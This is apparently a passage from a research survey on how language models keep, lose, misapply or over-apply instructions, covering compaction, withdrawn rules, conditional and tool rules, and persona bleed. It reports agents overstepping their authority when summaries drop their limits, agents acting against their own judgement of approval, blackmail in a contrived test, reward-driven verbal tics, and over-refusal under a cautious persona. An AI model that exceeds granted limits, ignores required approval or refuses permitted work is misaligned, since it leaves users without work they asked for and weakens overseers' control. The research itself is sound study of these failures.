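
In one version of Laban and Hayashi's study, the user ends the conversation by restating every piece of the task in a single message, so the instructions are no longer far back in the conversation. GPT-4o scored 76.6% with the restatement and 59.1% without it. When the same list was the whole conversation, it scored 90.9%. Restating the task therefore recovered about half of the loss, and the rest must come from the earlier conversation, which contains the model's premature solutions. GPT-4o-mini showed nearly the same split.

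The influence of earlier replies might also explain why accuracy in SEQUOR falls faster after an instruction is replaced. All the replies that follow an instruction given at turn 1 were written under it, whereas an instruction given at turn 41 comes after forty replies written under other instructions. Canaverde and colleagues did not test this, but they could do so by rewriting the earlier replies to follow the new instruction and checking whether accuracy still falls faster.

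### What compaction removes

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied what compaction loses. They ran several models in the same harness and varied when and how it summarised the work. One task was to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The first message set three rules: the agent must not copy the original, use the internet, or build its version around the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two.

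This test was small, with two programs and two runs of each setup. The researchers also examined real sessions between users and coding agents, where instructions about how to work and what to leave alone were lost from summaries about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The prompts that ask for these summaries may be partly responsible. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 such prompts, most of which ask for decisions and next steps, categories that don't cover standing prohibitions.

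These losses are easy to miss. For the two models with million-token context windows, compacting earlier and more often made little difference to task scores. This is because an agent can reread its own files to check its progress, but it can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation.

The office agent's rule about getting approval before sending email is the kind of instruction that compaction often loses. Salle and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived compaction about 17% of the time. That study used mostly open models and cut their histories at 100,000 tokens, so the figure may not hold for current commercial agents.

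Losing a rule does no harm if the agent never has a reason to break it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports on agents that had a legitimate task and an opportunity to exceed their authority. They never exceeded it when they had the full history or a summary that kept the limits on what they were allowed to do. When the summary left out those limits, they overstepped in 87% of runs. The harm therefore came from losing the limits rather than from shortening the text.

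A summary can also introduce an instruction that nobody gave. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, a user asks an agent to answer a friend's request for film titles. The summary lists sending the titles as the next step, and the agent sends every title it has found, including ones the friend didn't ask for. After compaction, the agent can't tell the summariser's plan from an established fact.

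Compaction does not reliably reset the model's behavior either. Ding and colleagues compared four Anthropic models before and after five compactions, and the gap in manner grew about as often as it shrank.

### Instructions that outlast their withdrawal

Zhu tested whether models still follow an instruction after the user withdraws it. In scripted dialogues, a user asks for several extra, empty functions in a program and later withdraws the request for one of them. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still included that function in 1.1% of finished programs when the user had asked for two extra functions, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. Occasionally the function appeared next to a comment saying that it had been removed. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never included a withdrawn function in about 600 programs each.

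The error was as common immediately after the withdrawal as several turns later. Earlier replies by the model can't have caused it, because each script contained only the user's messages and the model replied only once, at the end.

Varshney and Yadav measured both errors in the same dialogues, using formatting rules that the user adds, changes and withdraws. Omission by Llama-3.1-8B rose steadily over eight turns, while residue stayed between 9% and 13% at every turn after a change. In these small models, omission grows with conversation length, but residue grows only with the number of instructions. If the two errors have different causes, a method that reduces one may not reduce the other.

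Reminding a model of its rules may make it more likely to keep following rules that have been withdrawn, a failure called residue. Varshney and Yadav gave the model an accurate list of the current rules at every turn. When the list contained only live rules, the model followed more of them, and residue stayed at about its previous level (14.8%, against 13.0% without a list). When the list also named the withdrawn rules, under a heading that told the model not to follow them, residue rose to 38.0%. In Zhu's study, however, a single sentence noting the withdrawal cut residue from 13.5% to 8.7%. The two studies used different models, rules and forms of reminder, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

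Chen and colleagues tested a similar confusion in newer models. Partway through a task, the user proposes a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then accepts or rejects it. Accuracy was 5.6 points lower after an accepted change than in an uninterrupted conversation, and 8.1 points lower after a rejected one. Much of this drop isn't due to the change of mind, since two harmless clarifications at the same point lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Still, the new errors often contained the rejected or replaced value. Only the use of a replaced value counts as residue, because a rejected proposal was never in force. Both kinds of change also lowered accuracy when the whole exchange was in one message, so the confusion doesn't depend on a long conversation.

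*LLM Task Interference* (2024) reports that changing to a new task in the middle of a conversation can lower performance, and that the size of the loss depends only weakly on how different the two tasks are. But the experiment measured how well models did the new task, so the results don't show whether a model was still following old instructions or merely doing worse.

There is therefore little evidence on residue, the continued effect of withdrawn instructions on replies. By comparison, a single study, SEQUOR, scored 70,000 replies from each of eleven models for omission. Zhu searched the literature and found no earlier method that isolated residue. In the direct measurements by Zhu and by Varshney and Yadav, residue appeared in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on formatting rules and empty functions. Zhu found none in stronger models, which may mean that the problem is disappearing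 or that the test is too easy for them. In all of these tests, the user explicitly cancels or replaces the instruction. None covers an instruction that lapses without being cancelled, such as a length limit meant for a single day's summary, where a model has much less evidence that the instruction no longer applies.

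## Rules that apply only under a condition, with one tool or in one phase

When a user cancels or replaces an instruction, the model can find the message that did it, but a conditional instruction starts and stops applying without any such message. To follow the rule about risk notes, the model has to notice by itself that a price has come up. Rules limited to a tool or a phase are conditional too. "Ask me before you use the payment tool" applies when the model is about to use that tool, and "plan only, don't edit anything yet" applies until the user accepts the plan.

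### Judging the condition and acting on it

To follow a conditional instruction, a model has to judge whether the condition holds and then act accordingly. Either step can fail while the other succeeds. Suppose the office agent is waiting for the user to approve the list of recipients, and the user writes, "The list looks good, I'll just check it with Maria." One agent misjudges this as approval and sends the invitations, though it would have waited if it had understood the message. Another agent correctly notes in its reasoning that the user hasn't approved the list yet, but sends the invitations anyway because they were due today.

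The emails go out in both cases, so a test that checks only the outcome can't distinguish the two failures. They need different fixes, though, because a clearer definition of approval would help the first agent but not the second, which had already judged the condition correctly.

Ignoring a rule whose condition holds is omission. Applying a rule whose condition doesn't hold is a misfire, which is a form of overreach.

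### The two steps inside a model

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, looked for these steps inside three small open models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B. Each prompt contained a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight worked examples and a new number. The model had to complete the prompt with the right word.

The researchers used a method called activation patching. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. They ran the model on two prompts, copied the activations at one layer from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If its answer changed, the copied activations carried something that the answer depended on.

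Replacing an 8 with a 3 makes the condition false and also changes the answer from "dog" to "cat", so copying activations between those two prompts can't show whether a layer carries the condition or the answer. Thavarasa and Sukumar therefore added prompts that swap the rule's two answers. In the table, the first run always has the normal rule and a number above 5, so its answer without copying is "dog".

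| Prompt that supplies the activations | Its condition | Its answer | Expected result if the layer carries the condition | Expected result if the layer carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rule, low number | False | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, high number | True | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, low number | False | dog | cat | dog |

In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying at layers 20 to 22 almost always gave the results in the "condition" column. Copying at layer 23 or later gave those in the "answer" column. So the model first computes whether the condition holds and then turns that into a word, and the researchers could change the judgement without changing the rule the model applied to it.

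The judging stage appeared at a similar depth in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala. Of the 18 combinations of model and language, 17 met a strict criterion the researchers had set in advance. The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, narrowly missed it at the layer chosen using their selection rule but passed at a nearby layer. In English, the stage also appeared with other conditions, such as whether the number belonged to a given set.

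Thavarasa and Sukumar found that the stage for the action was less general and tied to particular answer words. In the later layers, they found a pattern of activations that switched the answer between "dog" and "cat" on every held-out prompt. When the rule used "fox" and "owl" instead, the same pattern changed the answer at most 1.3% of the time. In Gemma-3-4B, the only model in which they tried other languages, the pattern still worked when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, as long as the answers were "dog" and "cat".

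If judging is a separate stage in larger models too, a monitor could read the model's judgement before it acts and raise an alarm if the action contradicts it. That would catch the agent that acted despite judging the list unapproved. But the experiment was much simpler than an office agent's work, with short template prompts, clear-cut conditions and a few fixed answers to choose from. The researchers looked for an action stage only among fairly simple patterns, so a general one may exist in another form. They also discarded every item on which the model answered any of the four prompts wrongly, so their results describe how models succeed and can't show which step fails more often.

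### Conditional rules in real agent prompts

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, took the system prompts of 50 real agents, including Cursor and Manus, and wrote user requests to go with them. The resulting 707 inputs average 1,723 words and contain about 12 rules each. Some rules depend on the input, such as one to respond only if certain keywords appear. Others depend on the model's own output, such as a formatting rule that applies only if the model uses Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists.

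All 15 models did worse on conditional rules than on plain ones. They followed 24–42% of the conditional rules that applied, compared with 46–60% of the plain rules.

To find out which step was failing, the researchers took the conditional rules that four of the models had broken, removed the conditions, and ran the inputs again. They counted the original failure as a misjudged condition if the model now complied, and as a failure to carry out the rule if it still did not. Misjudged conditions made up more than 30% of the failures.

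This split is only approximate. A rule without an "if" is shorter and more emphatic, so a model that judged the condition correctly but neglected the rule the first time might comply the second time, and the test would wrongly count the first failure as a misjudgement. Conversely, if a model misjudged the condition and would also have carried out the action incorrectly, the test counts only the failure to act.

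The scores also don't count cases where a model applies a conditional rule when it shouldn't, because Qi and colleagues excluded every conditional rule whose condition didn't hold. A model that ignored every "if" and always applied the rule would lose no points for it. It might even score higher than a careful model, which would sometimes fail to apply a rule when it should.

Many conditions in real prompts are unstated. For example, a system prompt may include the rule "put file names in backticks", which applies only if the reply mentions a file. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the rules from each prompt and rewrite those with missing conditions in the form "If [condition], then [rule]". People then checked the results. The tested models were given only the original prompt, so they had to infer the unstated conditions. The published scores combine stated and unstated conditions, although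 the unstated ones are probably harder.

About a quarter of the inputs also contained rules about other rules, such as an instruction to follow only one of several formats. Models generally did worst when they had to make such a selection, which requires working out which rule applies before following any of them.

The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the absolute scores are out of date. Newer evidence comes from narrower tests.

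### Trigger words and near misses

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, asked models to classify medical notes and added an artificial rule to the question. For example, a note might describe a minor sunburn, and the rule might be to classify the case as an emergency if the code word "saffron" appears anywhere in the note. The tests mainly used decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Delaunay also tested an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5-4B, limited to a single token, for comparison. Because the models only have to pick an option, these experiments mainly test how well they judge whether the condition is met.

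Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed rules with a single code word in 94–100% of cases. They did at least as well (98–100%) when the rule named two or three code words and any one of them triggered it. The two smallest models often ignored the rules.

The models usually treated longer words that contained the code word as mentions of it. When the code word was "velvet" and the note contained "velvetwood", they were right only 28–31% of the time, but they correctly ignored other decoys, such as the near-synonym "satin", in 91–100% of cases. The wording partly explains this, since a rule about a word appearing "anywhere" could also cover longer words that contain it. A fairer test would specify that only the whole word counts.

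When a rule required two code words together, Qwen3.5-4B followed it in 34% of cases with three options to choose from, and in 96% when Delaunay turned the same decision into a yes-or-no question. Two of the decision models showed nearly the same gap. Qwen3.5-4B could evidently notice both words, so it may have failed to act on them when it had three options. Alternatively, a yes-or-no question may just make the model more likely to say yes.

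In a related experiment, Delaunay asked whether patients needed "immediate care", intending the term to cover only patients in danger of dying. The five larger models in this comparison also answered yes for 72–100% of patients who were urgent but stable, because they applied the term more broadly than Delaunay intended. Once the question stated that urgent and minor cases didn't count, those false alarms disappeared and accuracy rose by 15 to 25 points. People who write conditional instructions can therefore prevent some errors by stating which cases the condition excludes as well as which it covers.

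### Rules that fire once and rules that stay on

A model that correctly judges that a rule's condition is met must still work out whether to follow the rule once or keep following it. *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz, 2025) gives the example of a pizza shop's agent with two rules for when a customer is ordering a pizza. One is to offer a two-for-one deal, and the other is never to recommend pineapple. The agent should make the offer once but avoid recommending pineapple for as long as the customer is ordering.

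Karov and colleagues work on Parlant, a framework for building customer-service agents. Before each reply, a separate call to the model decides which rules to activate:

1. It checks whether the rule's condition holds at this point in the conversation.
2. It classifies the action as one-time or continuous. A continuous rule stays active while its condition holds.
3. If the action is one-time, it checks whether the agent has already done it.
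4. If so, it checks whether the condition has stopped holding since then and become true again, in which case the rule may fire again.

In symbols, a rule is active at turn t when

$$C_t \land (K \lor \lnot D_t \lor R_t)$$

where C_t means that the condition holds now, K that the action is continuous, D_t that the agent has already done it, and R_t that the condition has lapsed and returned since. The symbols between them stand for "and", "or" and "not". Applied to a short conversation, the procedure gives these results:

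| Turn | Customer | Two-for-one offer | No pineapple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks when the shop closes | Inactive | Inactive |
| 2 | Starts ordering a pizza | Active | Active |
| 3 | Asks for a topping suggestion | Inactive | Active |
| 4 | Has finished ordering and asks about parking | Inactive | Inactive |
| 5 | Decides to order another pizza | Active | Active |

Yang's state machine, described earlier, doesn't fit turn 3 well. The offer isn't dormant, because its condition still holds, and it hasn't expired, because it comes back at turn 5. To follow one-time rules, a model has to track what it has already done as well as whether each rule applies. If the model treats the customer as still ordering when they ask about parking at turn 4, the condition never lapses and the agent doesn't repeat the offer at turn 5.

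The model makes these judgements by filling in a form. It copies out the condition, explains whether it holds, copies out the action, answers the questions about repetition, and gives the rule a score from 1 to 10. Rules that score 6 or more become active, and the model then writes the reply in a separate call with those rules in its input. Because Parlant separates judging from acting, it is also easier to see which of them went wrong.

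Some of the form's rules of thumb are questionable. Prohibitions normally count as continuous and saying a particular thing counts as one-time, which is sensible. But an action with several parts counts as continuous if any part is. Karov and colleagues give the example of a rule to tell customers they are pretty and help them with their order. An agent that took this classification literally would repeat the compliment in every message. Also, under the prompt's rules, the model treats a one-time action as done even if the agent has completed only part of it. An agent that was supposed to send an address and opening hours, and sent only the address, might never send the hours.

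The researchers ran 87 test scenarios five times each with GPT-4o. The agent passed 90.2% with the forms, 86.1% when the model reasoned freely first, and 81.5% with no reasoning. In the 22 scenarios that tested only which rules to activate, it passed 84.2%, 80.9% and 70.4%, respectively. Many of the scenarios that the agent passed only with the forms were about whether to repeat an action.

Most of the benefit in those 22 scenarios came from reasoning of any kind. The forms added a gain of about four runs in 110, on the developers' own test suite. The comparison slightly favours the forms because their prompts included worked examples of how to fill them in, while the other prompts showed only the finished answers. Newer models usually reason before answering, so forms may help them less.

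### Rules for one tool

In Parlant, a developer also attaches each tool to at least one rule, and the agent can call the tool only while one of those rules is active. For example, the software doesn't offer the agent the refund tool during a chat about opening hours. But if the model wrongly decides that the refund rule doesn't apply, the agent can't give a refund when it should.

In most agents, all the tools are always available and the model has to choose which to use. In AGENTIF, models followed only 40–46% of the rules about tools. When Qi and colleagues examined 50 such failures from each of four models, the most common were using a forbidden tool and failing to use a required one. Wrong tool names and wrong settings were less common, so the models had more trouble deciding when to use a tool than operating it.

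*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 217 programming tasks in three coding agents: Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. Each task has about 33 yes-or-no checks, grouped by where the rule came from, such as the system prompt, a project file or a tool description. Other models judge each check from the full record of what the agent did. The tested models passed 80–86% of individual checks on average, but passed every check in only 10–28% of tasks.

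Claude Opus 4.5 had the best scores, at 86% and 28%. If its failures had been spread evenly and independently, it would have passed all the checks in fewer than 1% of tasks. So its failures must cluster, with no failed checks in many tasks and several in others.

The checks on tool descriptions cover things like correct settings and the order of calls. In Kilo, models passed 85–94% of these checks individually, but passed all of them in only 25–59% of tasks.

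Skill files were harder still for some models. A skill file describes how to do one kind of job, so its instructions apply only to that kind of job. The agent has to recognise the job, pick the right skill and follow its steps. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 passed all the skill checks in 58% of the relevant tasks and MiniMax-M2.1 in 12%. These scores don't separate failing to use the skill from using it badly.

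A follow-up experiment by Ding, Liu and colleagues is more informative about the two steps. When models had partly failed a task, the researchers told them which checks they had failed and let them try again. Four models then passed every check in 35–46% of tasks, up from 21–38%. A model given this feedback no longer has to work out that the rules it broke apply. Many of the remaining failures are therefore probably failures to act on those rules, although some may be new violations of other rules.

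OctoBench also leaves out conditional checks whose condition never arose. For example, an agent that edits no files can't break a rule to run the tests after editing a file. The skill tasks were designed to call for a particular skill, so they don't measure how often models use a skill where it doesn't belong.

### Rules about order and phase

It can be impossible to tell from the result whether an agent followed a rule about order. In an example from *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reply to her husband's email about dinner and then text him to check his email. If the agent sends the text first, both messages still arrive, but the husband has no reply to find until the email comes. To catch the mistake, a tester has to look at the sequence of tool calls.

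MultiVerse tests agents in simulated versions of 35 services, such as Gmail and Slack, with twelve models and five harnesses. About half of its 396 public tasks include instructions on how to do the work. In 30.6% of the failed attempts at those tasks, the agent produced the right outcome and an acceptable final message but broke an instruction along the way. An ordinary test of whether the agent had done the job would have passed these attempts.

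Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on rules about order, breaking 1.8% of them. Rules about procedure, such as avoiding redundant tool calls, were among the most frequently broken, and even the best model on these, GLM 5.2, broke 10.0%. These rates probably overstate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the task writers chose instructions that had made a strong model fail.

In tasks where the user has left something out, the benchmark's prompt also tells the agent to search the apps first and then to ask the user for anything it can't find there. The agent finished without getting any reply from the user in 29.5% of attempts. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of those in which the user replied. GPT-6 Astra consulted the user in 96.2% of attempts, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 47.7%.

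Agents can also get stuck in the search phase. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 tool calls in the OpenClaw harness, looking for information that only the user had. In a simpler harness, the same model asked the user for it. The rule to ask the user applies only when the information is missing, and an agent can't be sure of that while there is another folder to search. An instruction on how long to search would make the condition easier to judge.

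"Plan only, do not edit yet" means that an agent should plan first and wait for the user's approval before editing. A test has to check for edits made before approval, because an agent that edits early can end up with the same files as one that waits. An agent that never does any work would pass that check, so the test should also confirm that the agent still reads files while planning, which the instruction allows, and starts editing once the user accepts the plan.

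A code freeze, during which a team forbids changes to a live system, is a harder case. The agent's task often gives it a reason to break the freeze, such as a bug it could easily fix. It also has to respect the freeze at every tool call. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of respecting it at each call, and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 200 calls is about 18%.

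## Persona bleed, or style that reaches the wrong output

A persona is an instruction about who the model should be, such as "you are a cheerful pirate" or "answer as a cardiologist". Most of the instructions discussed so far have one visible requirement, like a table or a language, but a persona can affect vocabulary, length, the choice of examples and how readily the model asks questions at once. Its author can therefore hardly list everything it should not affect.

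Persona bleed occurs when a persona's style or traits appear in output that the persona's author didn't mean it to shape. Persona drift is the opposite error, in which the persona fades from output it should shape. A model can make both errors in one conversation. For example, an agent told to chat like a pirate might put "ahoy" in a contract at turn 3 and have stopped talking like a pirate altogether by turn 40.

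Persona bleed has two sources. In prompted bleed, the model applies a persona from its current input too widely. In trained bleed, developers rewarded a persona during training, and its habits turn up in conversations where nobody requested it. A user can usually stop prompted bleed by deleting the persona from the input, but can't do this for trained bleed because the input doesn't contain the persona.

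### The rule for ChatGPT personalities

ChatGPT users can choose a personality such as Friendly, Quirky or Cynical. OpenAI describes a personality as the style and tone of ChatGPT's responses to the user. If the user requests an email draft, code, a social media post or a résumé, OpenAI says ChatGPT should match the tone to the request and its context, "not necessarily to the personality you selected". In OpenAI's example, a user who has chosen Friendly asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs and gets plain, working code without the usual reflective chat.

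Most of the outputs on that list are for somebody other than the user. An employer who reads a résumé didn't choose the Cynical personality, and wit doesn't help a program run. The personality does apply to the message that accompanies the work, because that message is for the user. In OpenAI's sample replies to a request for a maze game, Quirky opens with "Nice, Pygame time" and Efficient has no introduction.

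The phrase "not necessarily" leaves room for the model's judgement. A user who has Quirky switched on and asks for a limerick for a friend's birthday card may well want a quirky one. The rule is a default based on what people probably mean, and the wording of the request can change it.

When a user chooses a new personality, it applies to all of their chats, including existing ones. An existing chat may continue in the old style for a while, because the model's earlier replies influence its later ones. This would be left over from the previous setting rather than persona bleed.

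OpenAI also says that a personality does not change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. Research on personas in other settings suggests that it is hard to change a model's manner without affecting its competence.

### What a persona changes besides tone

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from real chats in which a user had assigned the model a role and then given it a task. They wrote two versions of each request that differed only in the role. One request was for an explanation and code to help predict sepsis in patients with brain injuries, and the persona version added "as a data scientist". Both versions had the same one to three checkable requirements, such as writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a fixed phrase. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns in total.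 A program checked the requirements, and a language model judged the quality of the answers.

| Model | Requirements met without persona | Requirements met with persona | Change in expert depth, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | +20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | +18 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | +20 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | +19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | +8 |
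| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | +11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | +1 |

With the persona, most models gave answers with more expert depth, which is what users want from such a persona. In the sepsis example, the answer written with the persona used methods suited to rare cases and included a warning that the standard fluid treatment can endanger patients with brain injuries. But a data scientist persona shouldn't change the length of an answer from eight sentences to nine. Ji and colleagues therefore separate qualities that a role may change, such as depth and procedure, from requirements that should hold with or without it, though the persona affected both.

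The losses were largest for requirements that constrain the whole text, such as length limits and forbidden words, and smaller for titles and section labels. Answers with a persona tended to be longer, but length doesn't seem to explain the losses, which were just as large after the researchers adjusted for it.

The size of the loss is odd, however. The models that did best without a persona lost the most, and all eight scored between 52% and 60% with one. That would happen if every model failed on a fixed share of the persona prompts, perhaps because of how the researchers wrote them. Personas probably do lower scores, but 17 to 30 points may overstate the effect of a short role description in ordinary use.

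The effect on factual accuracy is uncertain. The main judge, itself a Qwen model, gave most models higher marks for accuracy with a persona. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 200 pairs, they gave the persona answers lower marks. The persona answers also tended to contain slightly more unsupported statistics, names and citations, but this difference disappeared after adjusting for length.

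Those personas at least had something to do with the task. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, also tried details that should make no difference, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". They gave nine open models 27 sets of questions with known answers, mostly on maths, reasoning and school subjects. For each model and set, they compared the worst-performing name or colour with the same model without a persona:

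$$\text{Rob} = \min_{p \in I}\,[M(p) - M(\varnothing)]$$

Here, I is the group of irrelevant personas, M(p) is the score with persona p, and M(∅) is the score with no persona. The value should be zero. In the worst cases it was almost −30 percentage points. The difference was significant in 14% to 59% of the sets, depending on the model and the kind of detail.

Picking the worst of twelve names exaggerates the problem somewhat. If names had no effect, and each independently had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse, about a quarter of sets of twelve would still contain at least one that did. But the researchers also ran a regression that averages over the personas and found a significant drop for irrelevant details. So the effect is real, though 30 points is an extreme case.

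Luz de Araujo and colleagues then tried telling the models to ignore irrelevant details and, separately, having them answer without the persona first and then revise the answer in character. Both methods helped the two largest models, which have at least 70 billion parameters, but tended to make the smaller ones worse. Revising also weakened effects the researchers wanted, because the revised answer stayed close to the first. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to a name.

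One debatable proposal is that a persona's relevant attributes should shape performance, so that "a person with primary school level education" does worse in an exam than a graduate. This is sensible for a novelist who wants a believable character, but a parent who uses the same words to get a simple explanation still wants correct facts. The model has to infer from the task whether the persona should affect the accuracy of its answers or only their style.

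### One persona in different situations

A persona can also help in some situations and do harm in others. In *R2A*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) wrote a persona of a professional who is accountable for results and commits to asking for missing information, admitting when a task is impossible, pointing out false premises, and holding a position unless better evidence appears. Each of the first three commitments ends with an "otherwise" clause that tells the model to get on with the task when there is no problem. When the researchers added this text to the input of Qwen3-8B, the model improved on six of 12 tests and got worse on the other six.

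They also trained a version of the model to behave this way without any persona in its input. Some of the results were:

| Test | No persona | Persona in the input | Trained, no persona in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a question when information is missing (higher is better) | 71.0% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Answers when nothing is missing (higher is better) | 73.0% | 54.5% | 77.3% |
| Handles trick maths problems (higher is better) | 20.2% | 38.5% | 37.5% |
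| Refuses requests it should accept (lower is better) | 21.5% | 69.5% | 43.7% |

With the persona in its input, the model asked more questions, both needed and unneeded. It evidently treated a set of conditional rules as general encouragement to raise problems. The unneeded questions are misfires caused by a whole character rather than a single rule.

Better wording did not solve this. Zhang and colleagues tested 165 versions of the persona, with stronger and weaker forms of its rules, on 672 questions. In general, versions that made the model step in more often when needed also made it step in more often when not needed. Without a persona, the model acted correctly in 58% of the cases that called for a question, a refusal or a correction, and in 86% of those that called for simply doing the task. With the original persona, these figures were 69% and 71%. The trained model reached 75% and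 82%, a combination none of the 165 versions achieved.

In the first of two training stages, the model learned who the professional is, when each commitment applies, and what complete examples look like. In the second, it practised on tasks without the persona and earned a reward for choosing the right action and doing it well. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the model answered in 99.9% of the cases that needed an answer but never asked a question in the cases that needed one.

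A separate experiment shows why the practice also mattered. Training only on descriptions of the professional and the commitments made the model 4.9 points more likely to answer once it had enough information, but 8.0 points less likely to ask when information was missing. Describing the limits of a trait during training changed the model's general tendency without teaching it where the limits were.

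These three studies measure how a persona affects answer quality. They do not check whether a pirate's vocabulary turns up in a contract or in the text of a tool call. To test for that, a tester could run the office agent on the same jobs with and without the pirate persona, then show a judge only the documents and emails and ask which came from the pirate runs. If the persona affects only the chat, the judge should be right about half the time. The tester would also have to confirm that the chat messages sound like a pirate, because a model that ignored the persona would also pass.

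### How the goblins spread

In the best-documented case of trained bleed, OpenAI's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, a habit nobody had intended to teach. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces how the habit developed.

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked the investigators to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem especially alarming at the time. Use of "goblin" rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that most of the mentions were concentrated in one place.

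Goblin mentions were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which ChatGPT offered at the time. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, so an average Nerdy response contained nearly 80 times as many of them as an average response elsewhere. In the system prompt for Nerdy, OpenAI had told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The published part of the prompt does not mention creatures.

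The investigators then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same tasks. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favor the outputs with creatures, scoring them higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI had meant to reward a playful style, and creature metaphors were evidently an easy way to score well.

This explained the goblins under Nerdy but not the remaining third. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only with the prompt. The absolute numbers could still be very different. For example, mentions would have tripled in both cases if they rose from 100 to 300 per 10,000 Nerdy responses and from 2 to 6 per 10,000 others.

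During reinforcement learning, the model produced more and more responses that mentioned creatures. OpenAI thinks that reusing some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning then strengthened the habit in the next model. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

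If the reused responses had lost their Nerdy prompt, the next model would have learned the style as its ordinary way of writing. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened. It also doesn't describe a training run that left out the Nerdy reward and kept everything else the same, which would be the cleanest test of the explanation. Mentions of creatures could also have risen both with and without the prompt because some other part of training favoured them. OpenAI's account is more likely, because the Nerdy reward was biased towards creatures and the mentions were concentrated in responses written under the Nerdy prompt.

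OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions, which affects only that product and doesn't change the model's weights.

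Filtering may also remove less than it appears to. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2026) examines three unwanted traits in a version of Gemini, including confusion about the date, and reports that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly badly. The main cause of date confusion, and of blackmail in a contrived test, was the teacher model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, taking answers from a different teacher removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not, apparently because the old teacher's remaining answers still passed it on. If the same holds for goblins, a filter on creature words could leave behind the whimsical manner that produced them, as long as a model with that manner wrote the rest of the data.

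### Why a reward for one persona changes the others

If a model stored a separate list of responses for every prompt, a reward under Nerdy would affect only Nerdy. A language model instead uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose that it gives response a to prompt x, and that the response scores better than average by an amount A. A simple form of reinforcement learning changes the weights θ as follows:

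$$\theta' = \theta + \eta A\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

Here π is the probability of the response, η is the size of the step, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which to move the weights to make the response more likely. For a small step, the effect on a different response a′ to a different prompt x′ is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(a' \mid x') \approx \eta A\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid x') \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

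The product on the right is positive when the same change to the weights makes both responses more likely. This is plausible when both responses explain a software bug using a goblin as a metaphor, even if only one follows a Nerdy prompt. To confine the habit to Nerdy prompts, training would need to counteract this effect, for example by giving ordinary responses a lower score when they mention goblins, but the Nerdy reward never scored ordinary responses.

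Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how such side effects add up. Let s be 1 if a response mentions a creature and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be the average of s over all responses. Let ω be a response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

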